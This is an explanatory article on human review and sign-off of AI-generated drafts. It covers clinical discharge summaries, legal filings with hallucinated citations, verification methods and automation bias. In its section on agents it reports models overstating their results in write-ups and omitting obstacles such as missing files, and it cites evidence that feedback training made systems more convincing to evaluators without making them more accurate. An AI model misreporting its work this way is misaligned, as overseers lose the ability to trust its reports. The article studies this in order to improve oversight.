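# Human review of AI outputs before sign-off: verification, deliberate pauses and accountability for errors

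## What reviewing and signing off AI output involves

Human review of AI output means that a person looks at what an AI model has produced before anyone acts on it. This has become ordinary professional work. Lawyers read briefs that a model drafted, programmers read its code, doctors read its clinical letters, and officials read its recommendations on individual cases. The review usually ends with a named person's approval, which clients, patients and employers rely on to stop errors before they do harm. In practice, this raises the questions of how well people catch errors and who should answer for the ones they miss.

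"Output" here means anything a model produces for use, such as text, a diagnosis, code or a recommendation. Most of the models discussed are large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate new text.

### One output, from prompt to patient

A discharge summary is the letter a hospital writes when a patient goes home, to tell the family doctor what was wrong, what the hospital did, which medicines changed and what should happen next. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* describes it as the main channel of communication between hospital and outpatient care, with direct effects on medication safety and readmissions. Writing one means collecting facts from scattered notes, which can take 15 to 30 minutes, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge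 Summaries*. Hospitals therefore have a strong reason to let a model write the first draft.

The University Medical Centre in Groningen, a Dutch hospital with about 1,300 beds, uses an AI tool to draft discharge summaries. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up in detail. OpenAI, the developer, built the model, GPT-4o. Epic Systems, the vendor, sells the hospital its electronic record software and built the drafting tool around the model. The hospital, the deployer, has limited control over the tool because Epic selects the model and wrote the prompt, the set of instructions sent to the model with every request. Epic keeps the prompt's exact wording confidential.

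Suppose a junior doctor, the user, is sending a patient home and asks for a draft discharge letter. The software gathers the patient's clinical notes in date order, adds Epic's prompt and sends both to the model, which returns a short account of the hospital stay. The model receives laboratory values, scans and vital signs only if somebody mentioned them in a note, so the draft cannot include a result that nobody wrote about. The hospital requires clinicians to review and edit the text, so the doctor is now the reviewer. The same doctor or a supervising specialist then approves the letter as its signer. The letter goes to the family doctor, who may change a prescription because of it. The person affected is the patient, who did not use the model and may not know it was involved.

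AI-drafted text can change a lot before it reaches the final letter. In *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption*, Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues (2026) followed 21 residents and 4 physician assistants at a Dutch academic hospital, who generated 379 drafts in nine weeks of live use. The clinicians copied text from the model in 58.5% of admissions, but the researchers could identify it in only 29.1% of the final letters. The second figure is probably too low, because the researchers would miss heavily reworded passages.

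One person or organisation often fills several of these roles. Stanford was both developer and deployer of a drafting tool that its researchers built and its doctors used on a Stanford ward. The tool ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. Eleven doctors received an email every morning with a draft for each of their patients. Other organisations split the roles. In a law firm, a paralegal may write the prompt, an associate may check the draft and a partner may sign the brief without seeing the prompt or the sources.

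### Four kinds of error

A hallucination is content that a model presents as fact but is invented or unsupported by its source. The term covers the first two of the four kinds of error a reviewer has to look for.

The plainest error is an invented fact. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, reports that a patient agreed to let an AI tool transcribe an appointment and later found a claim in a medical letter that she had used a drug she had never taken. A reviewer who looks for the source of an invented fact will find none.

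A misdescribed source is harder to spot, because the source exists. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, analysed comments from ten physicians at the University of California, San Diego who had tried a tool that summarises patient charts. One physician noticed that a summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as moderate, when the cardiology note had graded it as severe. A reviewer who only checked that the chart contained a note about the valve would have missed the error.

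The same physicians gave an example of an omission. A patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, but the tool's summary left this out, although one of the notes it summarised mentioned it. Because the draft contains no wrong sentence, a reviewer can notice the omission only by already knowing the record or by reading it.

Lastly, content that is correct in general can be wrong for a particular case. A draft might recommend ibuprofen for a sprained ankle, which is reasonable advice for most adults but bad advice for a patient with failing kidneys. A reviewer who checks the recommendation against a textbook will find support for it, and will catch the error only by considering the patient.

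Omissions seem to be the most common of these in clinical summaries. Kahl and colleagues counted 46 comments about missing information and 5 about hallucinated or erroneous content. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of 50 drafts in Seoul that found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Rates vary a great deal with the model and the task. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams and colleagues, 2025), 42% of the summaries that the older GPT-4 wrote for 100 emergency visits contained hallucinations, and 47% left out something clinically relevant. Omissions are also likely to be undercounted, since, as Kahl and colleagues point out, missing information is harder to detect than a hallucination.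 But not every omission matters. Song and colleagues checked notes that six doctors had written by hand for the same cases, and 21 of the 36 relevant notes lacked the item that the model had left out.

Software offers limited help in finding such errors. Conventional automatic scores for generated text do not detect a missing diagnosis or a misrepresented care plan, according to *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), which describes summaries used at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London. The hospital uses a second model to grade the summaries, but clinical staff also assess them.

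### Review, verification and sign-off

People use "checking" to mean review, verification or sign-off. Review is any human look at an output before use, however brief or thorough. Verification is narrower and involves comparing a specific claim in the output with evidence that does not come from the model, such as a laboratory report or the text of a judgment. In sign-off, a named person approves the output and lets it take effect. A person can do any one of these without the other two.

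In the Groningen evaluation, eight clinicians carefully reviewed summaries but did not verify them. They rated 292 pairs, each with one summary by a doctor and one by the model, without knowing which was which. They had instructions to watch for hallucinations and reported none. But they did not have the full patient records, so they could judge whether a summary was coherent and medically plausible, but not whether the patient had received the dose it listed. Their finding is good evidence that the drafts contained few absurdities, but much weaker evidence that they contained few false statements.

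Verification can also happen on its own. If a colleague phones a hospital pharmacist to ask what dose a patient went home on, the pharmacist can look it up in the prescription record and so verify one claim without seeing the letter or approving anything. Sign-off can happen without any checking, because a tired consultant can approve twenty letters unread and the system will store the same signature as it would after an hour of reading.

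A draft can make verification easy or laborious. *LCDS* (2025), which presents a system for generating discharge summaries, criticises existing tools for not linking statements to the passages they are based on. Without links, the reviewer has to search the record to check each claim.

A London case shows that sign-off can fail even when the check succeeds. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, describes a healthy man in his mid-twenties who was invited to an eye screening for diabetics, although he did not have diabetes. His family doctor's practice used Annie, an Anima Health tool that suggests summaries of incoming documents. An Annie summary in his record listed type 2 diabetes and probable heart disease, with medicines and doses, but he had gone to hospital with tonsillitis. The summary also gave the address of a "Health Hospital" in "Health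 City".

The practice's human reviewer was a staff member whose job is to summarise medical documents. According to Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the National Health Service (NHS), this person noticed the mistake and began correcting it, but lost concentration and saved the original version. The error took effect even though a human had to review every document before filing. A stored approval proves little beyond the fact that somebody approved, which is why some legal tests of human review depend on what the reviewer actually did.

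### Why review has become harder

Reviewing AI output was simpler when models made frequent, obvious mistakes. By late 2026 their drafts are often right, and sometimes better than the reviewer's own work. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a test on 1,294 hospital stays, half with an AI summary and half with the one a clinician had written at the time. Twelve doctors who did not know which summaries were AI-written found 92% of the AI summaries fit to sign with at most minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians'. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 26.2% of the AI summaries scored 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect data, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians'. The test used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since.

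Review is still worthwhile despite such results, because roughly a quarter of the AI summaries reached that harm score. But someone who has read fifty good drafts has little reason to expect a bad one. This feeds automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong or to miss problems it fails to flag. Reviewers can also make a good draft slightly worse. In Seoul, independent raters gave the unedited drafts 4.45 out of 5 for correctness and the versions edited by doctors 4.38, though this tiny difference was no longer significant when the researchers counted only each rater's first look at a case. Five of the six doctors did delete the invented splint, but the least experienced one left it in.

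The errors that remain read as smoothly as the correct text around them. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, one AI summary attributed a higher dose of a diabetes medicine to "worsening control" of the disease. The dose had gone up, but the reason in the record was that the patient tolerated the lower dose well, and the blood test that might have shown worsening had not yet been done. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in a children's emergency department where doctors removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions from AI drafts but caught only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. A wrong expansion is a real medical term in a place where such a term belongs, so it looks correct. None of the discrepancies left in the doctors' final records was rated as seriously consequential, so the trial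 is stronger evidence that doctors miss such errors than that those children were in danger.

Training may contribute to the problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, without making them more accurate. The report also describes the abilities of current systems as "jagged", meaning that they may succeed at a difficult task and fail at an easier one. Even if a paragraph on a rare disease is excellent, a reviewer therefore cannot safely assume that the date of the follow-up appointment is correct.

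The volume of material to review is also large. The Groningen hospital discharged 1,065 patients in a single week of April 2025. Kahl and colleagues cite an American estimate that clinicians spend over five minutes reviewing one patient's chart. At five minutes each, reading the charts behind that week's discharge letters would take almost 90 hours, not counting time for corrections. The doctors in Seoul, who worked on short emergency notes in a simulated record system, took a median of 32 seconds to finish each AI-assisted note.

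### Who answers for the result

Responsibility, accountability and liability for an error are easily confused. Responsibility here means being at fault for the error. Accountability means having to answer for an outcome, whether or not one caused it. Liability means having to pay or face punishment under the law. If a junior colleague in a hospital gets a letter wrong, the head of department may have to answer for it, and the hospital may have to pay even though nobody in its management was at fault.

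An early statement of why people sign for the work of machines is the line "A computer can never be held accountable", attributed to a 1979 internal IBM training document. The next line concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. The document's origin is hard to confirm. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces the image of the page to a 2017 social media post. The person who posted it later wrote that a flood had destroyed the original, and an IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding it. IBM's website nevertheless quotes the line at the top of *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), crediting it to "IBM Training Manual, 1979".

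A model cannot lose a licence, pay damages or appear before a disciplinary board, so an organisation that wants somebody to answer for an output has to make a person responsible for it. A signature does this, and in some professions it also certifies that the signer has made proper inquiries. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, gives a reason to name one person rather than several: "shared accountability often leads to no accountability".

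But naming a person does not settle who was at fault. Noble attributed the false diabetes record in London to a "one-off case of human error", but another NHS employee told Nolan that such errors are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Anima Health did not respond to Nolan's questions.

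## Checking output against evidence

The staff member who noticed the false diabetes record in London had one short document to compare it with. Most drafts contain dozens of claims, and the evidence for them is in many places, so verification requires splitting the output into claims, ranking them by the harm each would do if false, tracing each to a source outside the model, and recording the result.

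Splitting output into separate claims matters because one sentence often contains several. "The patient went home on 5 mg of bisoprolol because her heart rate stayed high" contains a drug, a dose and a reason. The prescription record can confirm the drug and the dose but may not confirm the reason, so a reviewer who looks up the dose and then approves the whole sentence has not checked the reason.

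The dose ranks well above, say, the name of the ward. Hom (2026), in *AI Output*, applies the same thinking to whole documents, with a quick check for the summary of a team discussion and hands-on validation for anything that feeds a key decision or a final audit report. A later section discusses how far down the list checking is worth the resources it takes.

The source used to check an output has to come from outside the model. Hom, who works in audit, also asks the model which parts of its output are uncertain and sometimes runs the same task in several AI tools. Both habits can help a reviewer find weak spots, but agreement between two models doesn't verify an answer, because both may have learned the same mistake.

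For each claim, a useful record lists the source the reviewer opened, the relevant passage and the result, which can be "confirmed", "contradicted" or "not found". "Not found" needs its own label because a claim without evidence is not necessarily false. The record also helps a signer who did not do the checking by showing which claims nobody has checked.

### Four questions for a cited source

When a claim comes with a citation, the reviewer can ask four questions in order:

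1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it contain what the draft attributes to it?
3. Does it support the point the draft is making?
4. Is it current, and does it apply to this case?

The order saves work, because nobody needs to interpret a judgment that no court ever gave.

Whether a cited source exists is usually the easiest thing to check, although a search result can mislead. In 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel in New York sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. He attached one of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", to his ruling. Westlaw and Lexis, the two major legal research databases, then imported the fake case's full text, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They removed it within days, but both have also occasionally linked a fake case to a real one with the same citation number. A reviewer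 should therefore match the name, court and year as well as the number.

To check what a source says, the reviewer has to find the passage. A quotation should match word for word, and a figure should match in digits, units and dates. Fixing the quotation alone may not fix the claim. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in a filing did not exist and submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases.

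Checking that a case supports the point it is cited for is harder than checking that it exists. According to Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, a real case cited for the wrong point will pass a check in KeyCite, Westlaw's tool for tracing how later courts treated a decision. Skimming the case may even reassure the reviewer, because it concerns a related area of law.

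Suppose a model drafts a memo advising a landlord to keep the deposit of a tenant who moved out without warning. The memo cites *Harlow v. Benson*, a case invented for this example, and quotes the words "a landlord may retain the deposit where the tenant leaves without notice". The reviewer finds the case, with the right court and year, and the quotation appears in the judgment word for word. But the sentence begins "Counsel for the landlord submits that", and two paragraphs later the court rejects the argument and orders the landlord to repay the money. The judgment therefore supports the opposite advice. The reviewer should record the claim as contradicted and remove the advice. Deleting only the citation would leave the bad advice in the memo without a source for the next reader to check.

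Even if the court had accepted the landlord's argument, the reviewer would still need to check whether a higher court had overturned the decision and whether it binds courts where the landlord lives. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Doctors have the same problem when a guideline has been withdrawn or a trial enrolled only adults, as do programmers when a manual describes an older version of a library.

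### Two documents that got through

On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. Nine days later, the firm told the judge in a letter that the motion contained AI hallucinations and other errors (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026).

The firm's AI policy required lawyers to check every answer and citation from an AI program independently, and the firm trained them to "trust nothing and verify everything". The firm admitted in its letter that this policy was not followed. It also had a process for reviewing legal citations, whatever their origin, but that review missed the errors too. Boies Schiller Flexner, which represented parties on the other side, found the errors and told the firm.

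Sullivan & Cromwell's letter came with a schedule of corrections to the motion and several related documents. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) counts roughly 40 corrections. The firm attributed some of the mistakes to human error. Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* reports that Boies Schiller had told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist.

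Deloitte's Australian firm had a similar failure in 2025 in a report for the federal employment department on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, found that the report contained references to publications that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The Associated Press reported in October that Deloitte would refund part of the A$440,000 the government had paid. Deloitte's revised version disclosed that the firm had used a generative AI model.

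Willison (2025) reproduces the note that Deloitte added when it replaced the 4 July report with a new version on 26 September. The new version corrected citations and reference list entries, and amended the summary of the Amato proceeding, a court case about an earlier automated scheme for recovering welfare debts.

The table matches the main errors in both documents to the question that would have caught them.

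| Document | Error | Question that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan & Cromwell motion | A case that did not exist | Does the source exist? |
| Sullivan & Cromwell motion | Wrong volume, pages and year for a decision called *Soundview Elite* | Does it contain this? The reviewer would not have found the passage at the cited pages |
| Sullivan & Cromwell motion | Quoted words about a party that "obscured the disposition of estate assets", which the correction replaces with other words from the same decision | Does it contain this? |
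| Sullivan & Cromwell motion | A decision described as granting discovery, which the correction describes as finding that service of a subpoena was proper | Does it support the point? |
| Related declaration by a liquidator | A section of the Bankruptcy Code cited for a 14-day delay that comes from a separate procedural rule (the firm did not think AI caused this one) | Does it contain this? |
| Deloitte report | Publications that did not exist | Does the source exist? |
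| Deloitte report | An invented quotation from a judgment | Does it contain this? |
| Deloitte report | Errors in the summary of the Amato proceeding | Does it contain this? |

A careful junior could have caught most of these errors by asking the first two questions, which require having the source open but little knowledge of bankruptcy or welfare law. Lack of expertise is therefore a poor explanation for the failures. Reviewers either did not compare the output with the source or did not do so carefully.

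A reviewer's motive may also affect whether errors are caught. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) notes that Boies Schiller had itself apologised earlier that year for AI errors in a filing against Amazon. A lawyer at another firm on the same side had introduced the errors, and Boies Schiller had failed to catch them. Two incidents prove little, but a firm may look harder for faults in an opponent's brief than in a colleague's brief that it wants to file.

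Deloitte maintained in its note that the changes did not affect the report's "substantive content, findings and recommendations". That may be true if the findings rested on other evidence, but a reader cannot easily tell which findings depended on the bad references. A record linking each claim to its source would have shown this. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, 2026) reported the same problem at KPMG, another large consultancy.

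### How many errors go unnoticed

The best-known count of such failures is a database of court decisions involving hallucinated material, kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It listed 2,184 cases on 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States (Vaquill, 2026), and 2,334 on 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). People without a lawyer account for most of the cases, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks.

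The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and thinks there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

The database cannot show how often errors slip through. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, describes it as a list of decisions in which generative AI produced hallucinated content, not a list of all fake citations in court filings. With some exceptions, it includes a case only if Charlotin can point to a court that found or implied that a party had relied on such content. It therefore omits errors that the judge and the opposing side both miss, and errors that a judge notices but doesn't mention. UNC Law Library's author, who has been reading these decisions, calls it "somewhat chilling" that they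 include only the lawyers who got caught.

The list probably also overrepresents errors that are easy to prove. Of the fifty most recent entries in a version from late January 2026, 47 involved at least one invented authority or document, while only 23 involved a false quotation or a misrepresented source, and two an overturned decision. A judge can establish in a minute that a case does not exist, but may need an hour to establish that a real case does not support an argument. The figures may also reflect a real tendency of models to invent cases more often than they misdescribe them.

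This makes the recent fall harder to interpret, because fewer invented cases would reduce the count even if misdescriptions were rising. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which observed in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law.

Published scientific papers offer a better measure of unnoticed errors, because researchers can check every reference without waiting for someone to complain. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 were hallucinated. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. The audit checked only whether sources exist, so it does not count real papers cited for claims they do not support.

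### What citations and automatic checkers save

Software can already do much of the checking of whether a legal source exists. The non-profit Free Law Project offers a free tool, Citation Lookup, that finds a case from its citation. A version for developers compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in the project's collection and flags the ones it cannot find. A flagged citation needs further checking, since a real decision may be missing from the collection. Commercial services called citators track whether later courts have overturned a decision, which helps reviewers check that it is current. Hicks, writing for Free Law Project, says that Citation Lookup does not test whether a case supports the point it is cited for and that this "still takes a careful read".

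Some newer checkers attempt that as well, including PelAIkan, which Charlotin built. In a Kansas case, *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court issued a warning without establishing whether the plaintiff's brief contained any hallucinations. PelAIkan identified at least two, along with several misrepresentations. This is encouraging, and it is also slight evidence that courts miss such errors. But Charlotin promotes the tool, and one case is too few to estimate a detection rate.

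Another approach is to reduce errors at the source through retrieval. The software searches a collection of documents, then gives the model the passages it found and asks for an answer based on them. Early results in law were disappointing. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools of this kind. The models behind such tools have changed several times since, so those figures are out of date.

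More recently, Haus Research audited Perplexity, a search product that attaches sources to its answers. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) reports that the audit covered 1,826 citations for factual claims about 210 technology companies. In 34.7% of cases, the cited page would not open or contained none of the relevant figures. Only 44.3% of citations for who runs a company passed, the lowest rate for any type of claim. Some pages may have opened for Perplexity but not for the auditors, so the share of false claims could be lower. Even so, a reviewer cannot use a page that will not open to confirm a claim.

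An answer based on retrieved facts can be wrong because the model misstated them, because the search fetched the wrong ones, or because the database itself is wrong or incomplete. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that answers questions about food and health from a database of facts extracted from over 155,000 scientific papers. When somebody asked why spinach is good for gout, the software recognised gout, but not spinach, as something to look up. A reviewer who compared the answer only with the retrieved facts could not have learned what the database held about spinach.

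Citations seem to help people who use them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how people handle wrong answers from AI. Source citations were associated with less reliance on incorrect answers, while explanations without sources could increase reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. The review suggests that a citation makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. General warnings that the AI may make mistakes had weak and mixed effects.

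These tools save most of the time a reviewer would spend searching for a source, but little of the time needed to read it. If models now invent fewer cases and misdescribe more real ones, a growing share of the remaining errors can be caught only by reading the source. Rules can lag behind this change. In May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require filers to verify that legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Those words plainly cover existence and probably cover quotations. It is less clear whether they cover a real, correctly quoted case that does not support the argument.

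### Evidence for other kinds of work

Many outputs have no citations, and the right evidence depends on what the model has produced.

Reviewers can check a clinical note against the patient's record and with the patient. In the record, they should use the most direct entry available, such as the prescription for a dose or the laboratory report for a blood test. An earlier letter is weaker evidence, particularly if a model drafted it too, because the note may have copied an error from it. The patient is often the better source for symptoms, habits and what they actually take at home. The woman whose letter listed a drug she had never taken could have corrected the error if somebody had read the letter to her.

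The best way to check a calculation is to redo it. Hom warns that AI can get totals, percentages and date arithmetic wrong, and personally recomputes any number that goes into a decision or a report. The new calculation should start from the original figures, not the draft's. If a model copies a cost of 860 as 680 and then adds the column correctly, a reviewer who adds up the draft's numbers will confirm the wrong total.

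For code, the usual evidence is a test, a short program that runs the code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. It matters who wrote the test. Suppose a shop wants free delivery on orders of 100 euros or more, and the model writes code that grants it only above 100. If the same model writes the tests, it may try 99 and 101, and both will pass. The shop will still charge for delivery on an order of exactly 100 euros. Somebody who writes tests from the shop's requirement, without looking at the code, is much more likely to try 100. Passing tests show only that the code works for the inputs tried, so a reviewer still has to consider which inputs would do the most damage if the code mishandled them.

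Mathematics allows the strictest check. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a proof so that a computer verifies every step. If Lean accepts the proof, the stated theorem follows from the assumptions, and the reviewer does not have to trust the model or follow its argument. A person must still read the formal statement to see whether it expresses what the author meant. In Lean, for instance, 3 minus 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, which cannot be negative. A theorem that uses subtraction may therefore be correctly proved and yet differ from the theorem its title describes. Contradictory assumptions are another problem, because any statement can be proved from them.

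On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% of them, or roughly 325, came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Human reviewers of those papers can concentrate on the statements and definitions. For the other 400 or so, a mathematician must follow the argument line by line, or somebody must translate it into Lean so that a computer can check it. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). A tired reader can easily miss a wrong sign, but a proof checker will reject any step that depends on it.

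An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by editing files or running experiments, and then usually reports on what it did. Agents need particular care because the report is short and clear, and a reviewer may check it instead of the work. The same model produced both, so the report cannot serve as evidence about the work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI described asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results.

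A report can also mislead by leaving something out. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI disclosed that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. A reviewer who reads only the task summary cannot notice such an omission. It is better to open the finished file, count the rows, run the code on a clean machine or repeat the key experiment. Logs that the surrounding software records automatically are also useful evidence, since the model did not write them.

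### Searching for what is missing

Tracing a draft's claims back to their sources cannot reveal omissions. To find those, the reviewer also has to start with the source, list what a complete output must include, and then look for each item in the draft.

For a discharge letter, the list would include every medicine in the prescription record, every outstanding test result and every planned appointment. This search would also have caught the transplant assessment missing from the San Diego chart summary. For code, the list is the requirements, and the reviewer looks for any that the program does not implement. For a legal brief, the reviewer can go through the client's earlier filings. Hicks notes that in Harvey's tests even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments from those filings or conceded points unnecessarily. A separate search for decisions that favour the other side is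 also worthwhile, since a brief can cite real cases accurately and still omit one that defeats its argument.

This search works only if the reviewer starts with a reasonably complete source. Lee and colleagues watched six people with food science experience check answers in their system. Some already knew a fact from their own field and so recognised that it was missing from the database. Users could not verify information that was missing from both the retrieved material and their own knowledge.

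## Checking output against professional knowledge

Reviewers rely on professional knowledge whenever no document can confirm that an output is right, as the food scientists did when they noticed a missing fact. A prescription record can confirm a dose, but documents rarely confirm that a diagnosis fits the patient or that a settlement offer suits the client.

Often the first sign of a problem is an implausible result. If a model drafts a forecast in which a bakery doubles its bread sales but spends less on flour, an accountant can suspect a mistake without consulting a source. The accountant still has to check the sales records and the suppliers' invoices to find out which figure is wrong.

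Experienced reviewers can also notice omissions that a list of required contents doesn't cover. For example, a programmer reviewing code that transfers money between accounts expects it to check that the sender has enough money, even if the written requirements never mention this.

General advice that does not fit the case is harder to spot. *Artificial Intelligence: Promise or Pitfalls?*, a case report, describes a hospital team that used ChatGPT to help decide how to protect a patient from blood clots. The patient was taking a blood thinner at the low dose used to prevent clots, but nobody had told ChatGPT this, and it cited studies of patients on the higher dose used to treat them. The team concluded that the current treatment could continue and the patient did not need a filter in the vein to catch clots. Consultants from another team then pointed out the mismatch. A reviewer who confirmed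 that the studies existed and that ChatGPT had described them correctly could still have missed the mismatch.

When reviewers check a draft against their own professional knowledge, reading the draft can change their opinion. Looking up a dose does not have this weakness, because the prescription record stays the same whatever the draft contains.

### How advice changes a judgement

Automation bias takes two forms. In the first, people follow wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of software that reads heart tracings. Clinicians accepted the software's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

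In the second form, people miss a problem because the software did not flag it. Research on colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera, suggests one way this may happen. Doctors look for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, and some use software that draws a box around anything that resembles one. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites an experiment with recorded examinations in which viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the software was on. Someone who looks around less is less likely to see a polyp that the software failed to mark. Similarly, a lawyer reviewing a drafted brief may improve its arguments without thinking of one it lacks.

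Overreliance means accepting wrong output for any reason, so it is broader than automation bias. A reviewer may accept an error because they trust the software, lack time or are unfamiliar with the subject. Underreliance is rejecting or altering correct output.

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. It does not require trust in a machine, and psychologists have produced it with irrelevant numbers. A person can also be anchored without accepting the advice. Suppose a pathologist looks at a tissue sample and estimates that 20% of its cells are tumour cells. The software's prediction is 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. Researchers express this shift as the "weight of advice":

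weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Here the value is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20), or 0.5. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite the argument that going about halfway towards the advice is reasonable when the adviser is well-intentioned and has judged independently. People typically move only about 30% of the way. Anchoring does harm when poor advice continues to influence someone who could have judged the case better alone.

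A wrong final answer doesn't prove automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the software. To measure the bias directly, researchers record people's answers before and after showing them the advice, then compare the two. The table lists the four informative combinations.

| First judgement | Advice | Final judgement | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Automation bias: wrong advice overturned a correct judgement |
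| Correct | Wrong | Correct | The reviewer rightly resisted |
| Wrong | Correct | Correct | The advice helped |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | Underreliance: the reviewer rejected good advice |

Rosbach and colleagues took this method from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, which found that wrong advice overturned correct judgements in 6% to 11% of cases across several medical fields.

### Trained doctors and planted errors

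Training is an obvious remedy. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from short written descriptions called vignettes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary reference sources, but did not have to. The researchers randomly chose 22 physicians to receive the recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, they planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

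Three doctors then scored the answers without knowing which advice each physician had received. They judged the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who received error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% of cases with planted errors.

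Because the advice was assigned at random, the planted errors are by far the most likely cause of the gap. The average probably understates their effect, since it includes the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was about 28 points.

It is less clear how much of this was automation bias. No group worked without ChatGPT, and the physicians did not record a judgement before they could see its advice. If a doctor would have misdiagnosed a case alone, an unaltered recommendation might have corrected the mistake, while a planted error would have left it in place. The gap therefore includes both harm from bad advice and help that the second group never got. Another experiment suggests that at least part of the gap is harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated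 diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made accuracy significantly lower than it was without AI.

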